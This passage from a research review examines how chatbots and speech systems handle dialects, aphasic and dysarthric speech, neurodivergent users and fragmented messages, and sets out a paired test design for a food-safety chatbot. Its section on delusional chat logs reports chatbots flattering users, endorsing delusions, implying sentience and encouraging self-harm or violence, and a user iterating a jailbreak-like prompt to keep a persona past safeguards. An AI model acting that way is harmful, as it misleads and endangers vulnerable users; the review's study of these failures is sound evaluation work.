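| After some users omit a symptom | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| In users' final answers | 39.3% | 38.3% |

The loss from start to finish is about 55 points, of which style accounts for only one. A live study with 600 responses in each group could easily miss a one-point effect, because chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points. A large loss in live use is therefore not evidence that a model handles unusual wording badly, and people may be unable to use a model safely even if its style gap is small.

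Testing tone and missing facts separately can help distinguish their effects. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave exam questions to models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, they added a false claim that other physicians had "ruled out" the right answer or had thought it "might not be" right. The more confident wording reduced accuracy more. In another test, they removed one kind of information at a time. On one set of questions, accuracy fell most without physical examination findings or laboratory results, which someone writing from home seldom has. On a harder set, it fell most without the patient's account of the symptoms.

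Doctors deal with missing facts by asking about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. A fair human comparison for a chatbot would therefore be a clinician who receives the same incomplete first message and may ask questions, which the medical students in MedPerturb could not do.

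Recent evaluations of chatbots suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in the Oxford study. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used messages that contained all the clinical information, and the chatbots failed to recommend immediate assessment in only 23 of 415 emergency trials. By contrast, *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. The two studies used different cases and systems, so complete information may not explain the difference.

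In the same evaluation of ChatGPT Health, some scenarios had family or friends play down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the recommendation was then much more likely to change, usually to less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The interval is wide, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A relative's opinion changes the content of a message, not just its style, and a doctor might give it some weight too.

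Real users who write in unusual ways may also leave out important facts. The message "frige died last nite. milk warm. stil safe??" contains all the information needed to answer it, but someone who writes as briefly about chest pain may not mention that the pain spreads to the arm. A rewording test would restore that fact before measuring the effect of the style. To find out how often real users omit such facts, researchers have to read their messages and know what medical condition each user had.

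## Recorded speech, user reports and conversation logs

Researchers who study what people actually said or wrote do not have to rely on imitations, but they give up control over the content.

The earliest relevant finding, which predates ChatGPT, comes from *Evaluating the Performance of Transformer-based Language Models for Neuroatypical Language* (2022). Liu, Liu and colleagues studied conversations in which autistic and non-autistic adults worked on tasks with neurotypical partners. They built a system to label features of speech that serve social purposes, using transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The system was accurate overall but significantly less accurate for autistic participants.

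The researchers suggest that autistic participants used a more diverse set of strategies for some social functions, which would fit Marocchini's view that neurodivergent people vary widely in how they communicate. A system that learns the most common strategies will miss the others. However, the system in this study labelled speech but did not reply to it, so the result is weak evidence of how a current chatbot would answer the same people.

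### Interpreting aphasic speech

Aphasia is a language impairment that often follows a stroke. People who have it may search for words, substitute wrong ones or speak in broken sentences. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?*, Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which words in such speech carry information. They used 16 transcripts in which people with and without aphasia described a drawing of a cat stuck in a tree. Two trained raters had marked each word as informative if it was intelligible, accurate and relevant to the picture. Fillers, false starts and repetitions did not count.

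Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B found between 25% and 51% of the informative words when the prompt contained only a definition, and 71% to 96% when it also contained worked examples. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, failed even with examples.

The researchers' main score, F1, combines precision (the share of words marked informative that really were) with recall (the share of informative words that the model found):

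F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They consider the scores with examples competitive. But about two-thirds of the words were informative, so a program that marked every word as informative would have an F1 of 0.80. The table compares that program's scores with those of the models when given a fixed set of examples. Kappa measures agreement with the human raters beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.

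| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Marking every word | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |

The models' kappas were above 0, so they did better than chance, but not by much. A simple classifier trained on 924 labelled words had a kappa of 0.30. The models' usual mistake was to treat uninformative words as informative, which would make a patient seem to communicate better than they do.

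Pittman and colleagues report that the models did worst on more severe aphasia, but the evidence that scores fall steadily with severity is weak. Scores were highest for speakers with mild aphasia, above those for speakers without aphasia, and lowest for speakers with moderate aphasia. The severe group contributed only 11 words. The measure may also explain part of the drop for moderate aphasia. Marking every word as informative gives an F1 of 0.80 if two-thirds of a speaker's words are informative, but 0.67 if only half are. A model that marks nearly every word will therefore score lower on a speaker with a smaller share of informative words, even if it understands that speaker equally well.

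The models also processed only about 16 words at a time, so they could not check whether a speaker was repeating something from earlier, as a human rater can. Larger models given the whole transcript might do considerably better.

### Transcribing dysarthric speech

People had transcribed the aphasic speech, so the models' mistakes were errors of interpretation. Voice assistants also rely on speech recognition, which dysarthria can disrupt. Dysarthria affects control of the muscles used for speaking, so a person may say the right words in the right order but pronounce them unclearly.

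Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, ran 732 recordings of eight speakers through eight commercial services in September 2025. Four services were conventional speech recognisers, and four were language models that accept audio. The main measure was the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words omitted + words added) ÷ words spoken

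The table gives the average rate for six of the services, in percent.

| Service | Mild dysarthria | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

Most services handled mild dysarthria about as well as they are known to handle typical speech, for which error rates below 5% are normal. With severe dysarthria, they got more than half the words wrong on average. Across all services, about 10% of the recordings from severely affected speakers were transcribed perfectly and 28% were completely wrong, so a user in this group cannot count on being roughly understood each time.

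Language models did no better than conventional recognisers on severe dysarthria, even though they can use context to guess an unclear word. Their guesses could also be misleading. GPT-4o transcribed "The misguided souls have lost their way" as "The soldiers have lost", which is fluent but wrong. For 38 of the 284 recordings in this group, it produced fluent text in another language.

A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word reduced this drift into other languages and lowered GPT-4o's error rate on severe dysarthria to 54.5%. The same instruction did not help the Gemini models with severe dysarthria, and a longer version raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%.

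A transcription error is hard to catch later if the resulting text is fluent. Suppose a speech recognition service transcribes "My fridge died last night. Is the milk still safe?" as "My friend died last night. Is the milk still safe?" The word error rate is only 10%, but a chatbot that receives this text will probably begin with condolences. Testing the chatbot on unusual written messages would never expose the problem, because the incorrect transcript is in standard English.

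The results for severe dysarthria come from only four speakers, whose average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%. Alsayegh and Masood left out the collection's recordings of speakers without dysarthria, so they had to compare their results with error rates from other tests. They also excluded recordings of one or two words, although short commands are common with voice assistants.

In the studies of autistic, aphasic and dysarthric speech, the speakers were doing tasks that researchers had set, not asking a chatbot for something they wanted.

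### What neurodivergent users report

People who use chatbots for their own purposes sometimes discuss the experience online. In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025) searched 61 Reddit communities for posts from November 2022 to January 2024 that mentioned ChatGPT, chatbots or similar terms. Only communities about autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia had enough material to analyse. From these, they sorted 1,653 posts, comments and replies by theme.

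The main uses differed by condition. In autism communities, 35% of the entries concerned communication with other people. Some users asked ChatGPT to explain why someone had behaved a certain way, or to give a work email the right tone, and one called it a "Human to Autist" translator. The leading theme was emotional support in social anxiety communities (34%), productivity in ADHD communities (26%) and learning in dyslexia communities (20%).

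The complaints are more directly about communication style. One user with ADHD found ChatGPT's answers very neurotypical and needed many rounds of prompting to get something that reflected their own thinking. Others did not know how to word a prompt to get the answer they wanted. Dyslexic users objected that they still had to read everything the chatbot wrote. An autistic user searching for words received stock statements that it was inappropriate to discuss autism in certain ways. These responses resemble false alarms from safety filters.

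Complaints specifically about neurotypical answers made up only about 1.3% of the autism entries and 1.7% of the ADHD entries, probably fewer than ten in each case. The evidence for the problem is therefore a handful of remarks, but the low percentages don't show that it is rare, because most of the entries were about something else.

Some autistic users had the opposite experience. One felt great relief that ChatGPT, unlike people, did not misunderstand their direct questions. One possible explanation is that a model trained on many kinds of text accepts a blunt question more readily than a listener who takes it for rudeness, since a style that is unusual in conversation may be ordinary in written instructions.

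Users also shared workarounds. One tried a popular prompt that tells ChatGPT to act as a life coach and ask detailed questions. Follow-up questions can recover missing facts, but this user's mind went blank when questioned, so they rewrote the prompt. Another user built a version of ChatGPT that restates an employer's instructions without hidden meanings.

#### Who posts

People choose whether to post, and this self-selection can make bad answers seem more or less common than they are. Suppose that 10% of a group's chatbot users get answers that suit them badly. If these users are five times as likely to post as satisfied users, they will write 36% of the posts. If most of them give up on chatbots and are only half as likely to post, they will write about 5%.

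Reddit may also underrepresent people who find writing hard. The search returned 441 entries from dyslexia communities and more than 29,000 from autism communities, though much of this gap may be due to the communities' different sizes.

The study provides little evidence about wording. Carik and colleagues paraphrased the posts they quote to protect people's privacy, so readers cannot see how the users wrote. They also did not run users' prompts to test whether rephrasing them or leaving out a diagnosis would have improved the answers. None of the four researchers identifies as neurodivergent, and they acknowledge that they may have misrepresented some experiences. The posts are most useful for suggesting what to test, such as whether a model stops asking questions when a user tells it to.

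### Logs of delusional conversations

Some of the Reddit users worried about becoming too attached to a chatbot that said exactly what they wanted to hear. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which this kind of agreement went badly wrong. They analysed chat logs from 19 people who had developed delusional ideas, such as having supernatural powers or having invented faster-than-light travel, while talking to chatbots. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence.

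The logs came from consenting people who had answered a survey about psychological harm or belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group. Journalists referred some of these people. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Among messages whose model the researchers could identify, 81% involved GPT-4o and 12% GPT-5, both since superseded.

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and defined 28 things a user or chatbot might do in a message. Gemini 3 Flash then read every message, together with the three before it, and scored how well each relevant definition fitted. A score of at least 7 out of 10, or 9 for some definitions, counted as a match. To check the labels, human raters judged 560 items, half of them matches and half chosen at random, and agreed with Gemini 78% of the time.

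The researchers' main finding is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. They report signs of it in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, although a chart caption in the same paper gives the figure as more than 70%. The labels are more reliable for some behaviours than for others. The table gives rates averaged over participants.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Gemini's matches that human raters confirmed |
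|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the user or their views | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |

If the human raters were right, Gemini greatly overcounted how often the chatbots attached grand significance to the user. The estimate for affirmation is more reliable, since more than half of the chatbots' messages affirmed the user even if a sixth of those labels are wrong. But chatbots also often affirm people and restate what they said in ordinary conversations, so the 80% figure alone does not show that anything unusual was happening. Claims of sentience are stronger evidence, because a chatbot has no good reason to make them to someone who sincerely believes it is conscious.

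#### Messages about suicide and violence

The most serious failures involved fewer messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's summary, but in 17% according to another passage. One participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

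The researchers checked all of these user messages by hand, but not all of the replies. In their validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten replies that Gemini had labelled as enabling self-harm, and three of the ten it had labelled as enabling violence. The true rates of harmful replies may therefore be lower than reported. The messages also came from very few people, since only three participants sent five or more about suicide and only two sent five or more about violence. Some replies were still clearly dangerous. When one user wanted to kill employees of an AI company, the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect his AI girlfriend and then take revenge.

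#### What kept the conversations going

Messages that expressed romantic interest tended to come before long stretches of further conversation. For each kind of message, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the message is of this kind, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The ratio e^b₁ estimates how much longer the rest of the conversation is after such a message. For romantic interest, it was more than 2.

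This does not show that romantic messages prolonged the conversations. The equation has no term for the individual, so it mixes differences between one person's conversations with differences between people. If one participant had a romance over thousands of messages and another had short chats about physics, romance would predict length even if it had no effect. Comparing each person's romantic conversations with their other ones would remove some of this confusion.

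### A sample chosen for its outcome

Everyone in the study had reported harm or had a log that reached researchers through a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no evidence of delusions. This selection is sensible for studying delusional conversations closely, but it makes it impossible to estimate how often they happen. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many comparable people used chatbots without harm.

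The absence of ordinary users also makes it hard to say whether sycophancy is dangerous. The quantity of interest is the risk of harm for someone whose chatbot is sycophantic:

P(harm | sycophancy) = P(sycophancy | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(sycophancy)

The logs provide information only about P(sycophancy | harm), the chance that a harmed user's chatbot was sycophantic. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users comes to harm, and that all of them had sycophantic chatbots. If 90% of all users have sycophantic chatbots, the risk for those users is 1.1 in 10,000, barely above average. If only 10% do, their risk is 10 in 10,000. The logs of harmed users would look the same either way.

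The large number of messages does not solve this problem, because they come from only 19 people, one of whom contributed 31% of them. The researchers averaged over participants for their main percentages, which stops that person from dominating the results but does not make the group representative.

### Did unusual messages cause these failures?

The delusion logs may seem the clearest case of harmless users causing the kind of failure that attackers seek. Most of these users wanted only companionship, a screenplay or help with an idea, yet chatbots told some of them that they had superhuman powers and encouraged a few to harm themselves or others. An attacker would have to make an effort to get such replies from a model with safeguards.

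The conversations also resemble an attack in some ways. Users returned to the same theme over hundreds or thousands of messages, and each agreeable answer became part of the text that the model read before writing the next one. Moore and colleagues cite research in which models' stated beliefs and behaviour changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion. Attackers can exploit this by leading a model gradually towards something it would refuse if asked directly, and a lonely or excited user may lead it there unintentionally.

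One participant came even closer to attacking the model. This user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it, much as people develop jailbreaks. But the user seems to have believed that the message was keeping a companion alive, and would not have seen the result as a failure. Whether such a message is adversarial therefore depends on whether the term is defined by the sender's purpose or by the method.

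A good counterargument is that much of what these users wrote was unusual in content rather than in style. "I think I love you" is an ordinary English sentence. "Can you list my powers I have currently in my body" is nearly one too, and correcting its grammar would not change the right answer, which is that the user has no such powers. A model that listed some would be going along with the belief, and there is no reason to think tidier wording would have prevented that.

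In some conversations, the strange ideas came at least partly from the chatbot. One participant came to believe that they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another, while discussing whether AI is sentient, gave the chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted the idea. This evidence should have brought the conversation back to reality, but the chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something.

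The chatbot may also have influenced how users wrote. Several participants ended up using ritual language, prophecies or obscure metaphors after long exchanges with a model that wrote the same way. If the conversation made their style stranger, then that style is a result of the failure as well as a possible cause, and counting odd phrases in the log cannot separate cause from effect.

The logs are strong evidence that people who mean no harm can trigger serious failures, but weak evidence that an unusual communication style causes them. The models' agreeableness is the simpler explanation, because it would account for the failures in plainly worded conversations as well as in strange ones. The length of the conversations may have made their agreeableness worse. Moore and colleagues cite a simulation study that found, according to its title, that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spirals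 "Even in Ideal Bayesians", meaning people who weigh evidence perfectly. If that holds outside the simulation, these spirals can happen without a strange style or poor reasoning.

Separating these causes requires varying them one at a time. A tester could state the same delusional belief in one plain sentence and in a long, insistent, digressive message, then write an equally long and insistent message about something true. If the model endorsed the delusion in both the short and long versions, the style would not be the cause. If it endorsed the delusion only in the long version, the length or manner would matter, and shortening the message without making it calmer would help show which. Researchers have built simulated users to test whether chatbots encourage delusions, and could use them to make the same comparison over many turns without involving a vulnerable person.

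## Designing a test across varied users

A good test combines controlled rewording with studies of real users, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. It starts with rewording, which takes little effort, and then checks whether real users run into the same failures.

Suppose a city's health department plans to offer a chatbot that answers food safety questions. The department wants to know whether the chatbot works for people who type in hurried fragments, such as "frige died last nite. milk warm. stil safe??"

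### Users, harms and features

The department should first list who will use the chatbot and which errors would hurt them. Telling someone to drink spoiled milk is worse than telling them to pour away good milk, so the test should count the two errors separately. The department should also decide beforehand how large a gap it would act on, because it will be tempting later to choose a limit that the chatbot meets.

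The next step is to choose features of style, such as dropped verbs or misspellings, before choosing groups of users. A tester can add or remove one feature and see its effect, whereas a group label covers many features at once. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families and found that rewording questions as casual speech reliably lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

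The researchers tested whether fillers (words like "um") were responsible by adding them to the original questions and changing nothing else. The Llama model's accuracy fell to 54.9%, almost exactly its score on the full casual version (54.7%). But removing the fillers from the casual version did not restore any model's accuracy. Both experiments were needed to show that fillers alone can lower accuracy in some models, and that other features of casual speech can lower it without fillers.

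Dialect can also be tested one feature at a time. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) sorted sentences by their grammar and measured how strongly six open models from 2024 and 2025 favored continuing them in standard English. The preference was strongest after constructions such as "ain't nobody". Results for each construction give a developer something more specific to work on than one score for the whole dialect. Once a feature has caused failures, the department needs to know which groups write that way and how often.

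### Writing and checking the pairs

Real messages are the best starting point. The same study began with tweets in African American English and had a Gemini 3 model translate them into standard English, producing 17,479 sets of matching texts. Most earlier benchmarks turned standard English into dialect, which the researchers say underestimates the effects of real dialect. Tweets rarely contain a question with a right answer, so the health department would do better to start with questions residents have already sent to its helpline.

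If test designers have to write the prompts themselves, small changes are safest. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tested image and video generators with pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". Two speakers of the dialect checked each pair, and both had to agree that the prompts meant exactly the same thing and that the dialect version was not ambiguous.

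Even with such small changes, this check removed 35.9% of the prompts. Some of the rejected prompts may have been natural, since people write ambiguous sentences, but an ambiguous prompt has no single right answer. The department should therefore test ambiguous messages separately and accept a clarifying question as a good reply.

Checkers should rate meaning and form separately, because a fluent rewrite can still leave out a word such as "warm". Three native speakers rated them this way in a study of Greek dialects, *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025). *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for making dialect resources with language models, says that reviewers' disagreements can be evidence of variation within the dialect. A tester who always goes with the majority may delete wording that is normal in one city but odd in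 another.

A round trip through translation gives a further check. The researchers who worked with tweets translated each standard version back into dialect. They then calculated

consistency = P(same answer to dialect and standard | same answer to the original dialect and the round trip)

The condition after the bar excludes texts for which the round trip changed the model's answer, because the translation may have changed their meaning. Gemma-3-27B gave the dialect and standard versions the same sentiment label 84.9% of the time before this exclusion and 86.6% after it. The difference is within the margin of error, so mistranslation probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency. But the exclusion also removes texts that the model labels inconsistently for other reasons, so the second figure may overstate its consistency.

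Whoever restyles the prompts should also reword each one in plain standard English, to show whether rewording alone lowers accuracy.

Meaning checks can distort the comparison if they remove harder questions from one style than from another. Truong and colleagues corrected for this by sorting the original prompts into ten levels of difficulty and reweighting the results to restore the original mix of levels. With enough prompts, it is simpler to compare only those that passed the checks in every style.

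### Scoring the answers

The department should score correctness, refusal, tone and effort separately. Refusals and wrong answers need different fixes. Raters should judge tone without seeing the user's message, so that their opinion of the writing does not affect the score. Effort includes how many messages a user has to send and how many questions they have to answer. A chatbot might give everyone the right answer but first ask three questions of people who write in fragments.

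### A worked example

Suppose that the department has 400 questions, each in plain standard English and in fragments, and that the chatbot answers them as follows.

| | Fragments: correct | Fragments: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: correct | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| Standard: wrong | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

Accuracy is 80% in standard English and 74% in fragments. The chatbot lost 40 correct answers and gained 16, so the style gap is (40 − 16) ÷ 400, or 6 points. The flip rate is (40 + 16) ÷ 400, or 14%. The standard error of the gap is

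√[(flip rate − gap²) ÷ n] = √[(0.14 − 0.06²) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.0185

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a gap of between 2.4 and 9.6 points.

If style made no difference, a changed answer would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and the 56 changes should split roughly 28 to 28. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

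(40 − 16)² ÷ (40 + 16) ≈ 10.3

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 750 tests. The calculation excludes the other 344 questions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same test to compare a model's results on 164 programming problems under different instructions. An exact version of the test is safer when only a few answers change, which is why *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) uses it.

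Now suppose that the department had tested 400 questions in standard English and 400 unrelated ones in fragments, with the same two scores. The standard error would be

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.030

and the interval would run from 0.2 to 11.8 points. The test would barely detect a gap, and the department would need more than 1,000 questions in each style to match the precision of the 400 pairs.

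Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the advantage with a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works equally well for one model and two styles:

SE(paired)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

A question that is hard in standard English is usually hard in fragments too. In this example, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.62, and the last term removes more than half of the variance.

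The calculation assumes 400 separate questions. If the department had written only 100 and reworded each in four ways, the four results for each question would tend to be correlated. If all four always agreed, the test would have only 100 independent results, and the interval would run from −1.2 to 13.2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on one reading test with many questions about each passage.

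The chatbot's answers may also vary when the wording stays the same, so the department should send the standard prompts twice. If 10% of answers changed between correct and incorrect across the two runs, ordinary inconsistency would account for most of the 14% flip rate. It would not explain the 6-point gap, because random changes should go equally in both directions.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would make its answers to the same prompt vary less, but Miller advises against it. A chatbot that gives the right answer 60% of the time might then appear to give it every time. Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt also reduces the variation, without changing the chatbot.

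### Testing twelve styles

Suppose that the department tests 12 styles instead of one, each on 400 pairs, and that none of them affects accuracy. If the comparisons were independent, the worst style would still appear to lower accuracy by about 3 points on average, because the expected maximum of 12 random results is about 1.63 standard errors above zero (1.63 × 1.85 ≈ 3.0). There would also be a 46% chance that at least one style showed a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Using the same standard answers in all 12 comparisons makes their errors correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the worst style's apparent drop to about 2 points.

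The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* also uses, sets a stricter standard. The tester ranks the 12 p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result. The smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 12 (about 0.004), the next below 0.05 ÷ 11, and so on until one fails. The paired result for fragments (p ≈ 0.001) would pass even the strictest limit, but the unpaired result (p ≈ 0.04) would not.

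For very large numbers of comparisons, researchers often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method instead. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied it to 408 comparisons at once.

These corrections help establish that a gap exists, but they do not correct its size. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common measures of inequality between groups, such as the difference between the best and worst scores, are too high on average, even when all the groups are truly equal. This overestimate is largest when some groups are small. On a widely used dataset about adults' incomes, differences that had seemed significant were no longer significant after the overestimate was corrected.

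In the department's test, if each of the 12 styles truly lowered the score by 3 points, the worst would appear to lower it by about 6. The department should therefore retest the worst style on 400 new questions and use only the new result to estimate the gap.

### Which prompts to test

The choice of prompts determines what the failure rate means.

| How the tester chooses prompts | Question it answers | Main weakness |
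|---|---|---|
| Random sample of users' messages | How often does the chatbot fail overall? | It contains few messages in rare styles |
| A fixed number from each group or style | Whom does the chatbot serve worst? | It does not show how common each style is |
| Search for the worst harmless wording | Can any harmless wording cause this failure? | Its success rate is not users' failure rate |

Random sampling estimates the average loss over all users. If 2% of the department's messages are written in fragments, a random sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few to measure a 6-point gap. Sampling 400 messages from each style provides enough to measure the gap and estimate the loss for the worst group. The department can still calculate overall accuracy by weighting the results by each style's share of messages. If accuracy is 80% on 98% of messages and 74% on the other 2%, the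 overall figure is 79.9%.

Searching for the permitted wording with the highest loss is useful when a single failure would be serious. The department could look for harmless questions that lead the chatbot to recommend spoiled food. It would need rules about which rewordings are realistic, and people to enforce them. Jones and colleagues had people check their results and released 117 altered instructions that passed.

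A test can use less computation by giving each question only one randomly chosen variation, as Kondrup and colleagues do in a smaller version of their benchmark. This keeps the test the same size and gives a fair overall estimate. But 400 questions split among 12 styles would leave only about 33 pairs per style, so each style's gap would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction.

### How a test can mislead

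A few damaged prompts can account for most of a gap. Suppose 20 of the 400 prompts rewritten in fragments left out that the milk was warm, and the chatbot got all 20 wrong. With that fact included, it would probably have got about 16 of them right, so the damage would account for 4 of the 6 points. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, models given casual wording often set up the wrong problem. A fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had written the casual versions, so those prompts are worth checking for errors that could have caused some of these mistakes.

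LLM judges can prefer one form of writing regardless of content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, but four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges comparing answers in two languages mostly favoured the English one when the question was in English.

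Neither study tested dialect or fragments. But models sometimes mirror their users' style, so a judge that scores formal prose higher could rate equally good answers differently. Asking the judge a narrow question, such as whether the answer tells the user to throw the milk away, reduces the effect of style on the score. The department can also give the judge the same answer in two styles and check that the scores match.

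Rewrites may exaggerate the style they imitate. *DialectLLM* (2026), a system for generating conversations in different dialects, was designed to avoid the exaggeration of earlier systems, and annotators preferred its output to that of a recent competitor about 99% of the time. That preference doesn't establish that the text is authentic. Counting how often a feature appears in the rewrites and in real messages is a more direct check. If real writers drop "is" in one sentence out of five and the rewrites drop it in every sentence, the test measures the effect of a style that real writers don't use.

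Even with these precautions, an average can hide a large gap that affects only one group. The net loss of 24 answers in the worked example could be spread over all 400 questions, or it could fall entirely on 100 questions about baby formula. In the second case, the gap would be 24 points for parents of infants and zero for everyone else. The department could find such a pattern by comparing many groups, but with that many comparisons a pattern could appear by chance, so the department would have to confirm it on new questions.

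### Confirming the result with real users

The department should then have people who write in fragments ask the chatbot their own questions. Simulated users are a poor substitute because they tend to be more cooperative than people. The real users should also decide when an answer is good enough. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tests models this way and records how much work the conversation was for the user and how well the result matched what they wanted.

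An unpaired comparison of two groups of users would need about 770 questions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap, even if every question came from a different person. A paired test would need only about 300 pairs. The department can create pairs by taking messages that users actually sent, rewriting them in standard English and running both versions. If the answers improve, the original wording was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the users may have left something out or misunderstood the reply, and work on style would not help them.

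### Repairs and how to retest them

#### Clarifying questions

A chatbot that cannot tell what a message means can ask the user to clarify. This works best when a fact is missing, and less well when the message already contains everything the answer needs, as in "frige died last nite". Both versions of a paired prompt contain the same facts, so if the chatbot asks more questions about the version written in fragments, the user is doing extra work because of their style.

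Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to ask questions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead trained a model with two rewards. The first increased when the user's reply made the correct answer more likely. The second rewarded or penalised asking depending on whether the request was ambiguous.

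*LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with simulated users. GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. A question also helps only if the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore trains a model to consider both how much the information matters and whether users can supply it when asking about software tasks.

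#### Rewriting the message

Another repair is to translate unusual messages into standard language before the chatbot reads them. *ViDia2Std* (2026) did this for Vietnamese dialects, and a sentiment classifier's accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. But the classifier mislabelled 80 sentences (5% of the total) that it had labelled correctly before translation. The net gain of 11 points implies that roughly 16% of the sentences went from a wrong label to a correct one. In the study's error analysis, 44 cases (17.5%) arose because the translation had changed the meaning.

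A repair can also help on average while widening the gap for some users. Zhou, An and colleagues gave the picture generator DALL-E 3 short prompts in dialects other than standard English. The table shows how far, in percent, its scores fell below its score on standard English prompts.

| Dialect | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| British | 3.6 | 6.5 |
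| Chicano | 42.0 | 26.9 |
| Indian | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| Singaporean | 25.6 | 12.7 |
| Average | 24.4 | 18.3 |

The average gap shrank by about 6 points, but it grew for African American and British English, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. Each figure is relative to the score on standard prompts under the same conditions, so part of this growth could come from better pictures for standard English rather than worse ones for the two dialects.

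#### Training on varied language

Training can teach a model to understand more kinds of writing without changing how it writes. Painter and colleagues found this with DiaLLM, a set of small open models they trained further on 18 varieties of English. Their version of Qwen3-8B, which they also fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, handled African American English better than the original, but the models' own answers still contained almost no dialect. Dialect features appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the models on answers that a rule-based program had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

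The researchers then tried three methods of strengthening the dialect. Llama-3.1-8B's score for recognising sentiment in Indian English stayed between 81 and 83 with all three, so a test of understanding alone would have found little difference between them. People who read the answers did notice differences. The method that most increased the reward for dialect features was the one they least often chose as the most dialectal.

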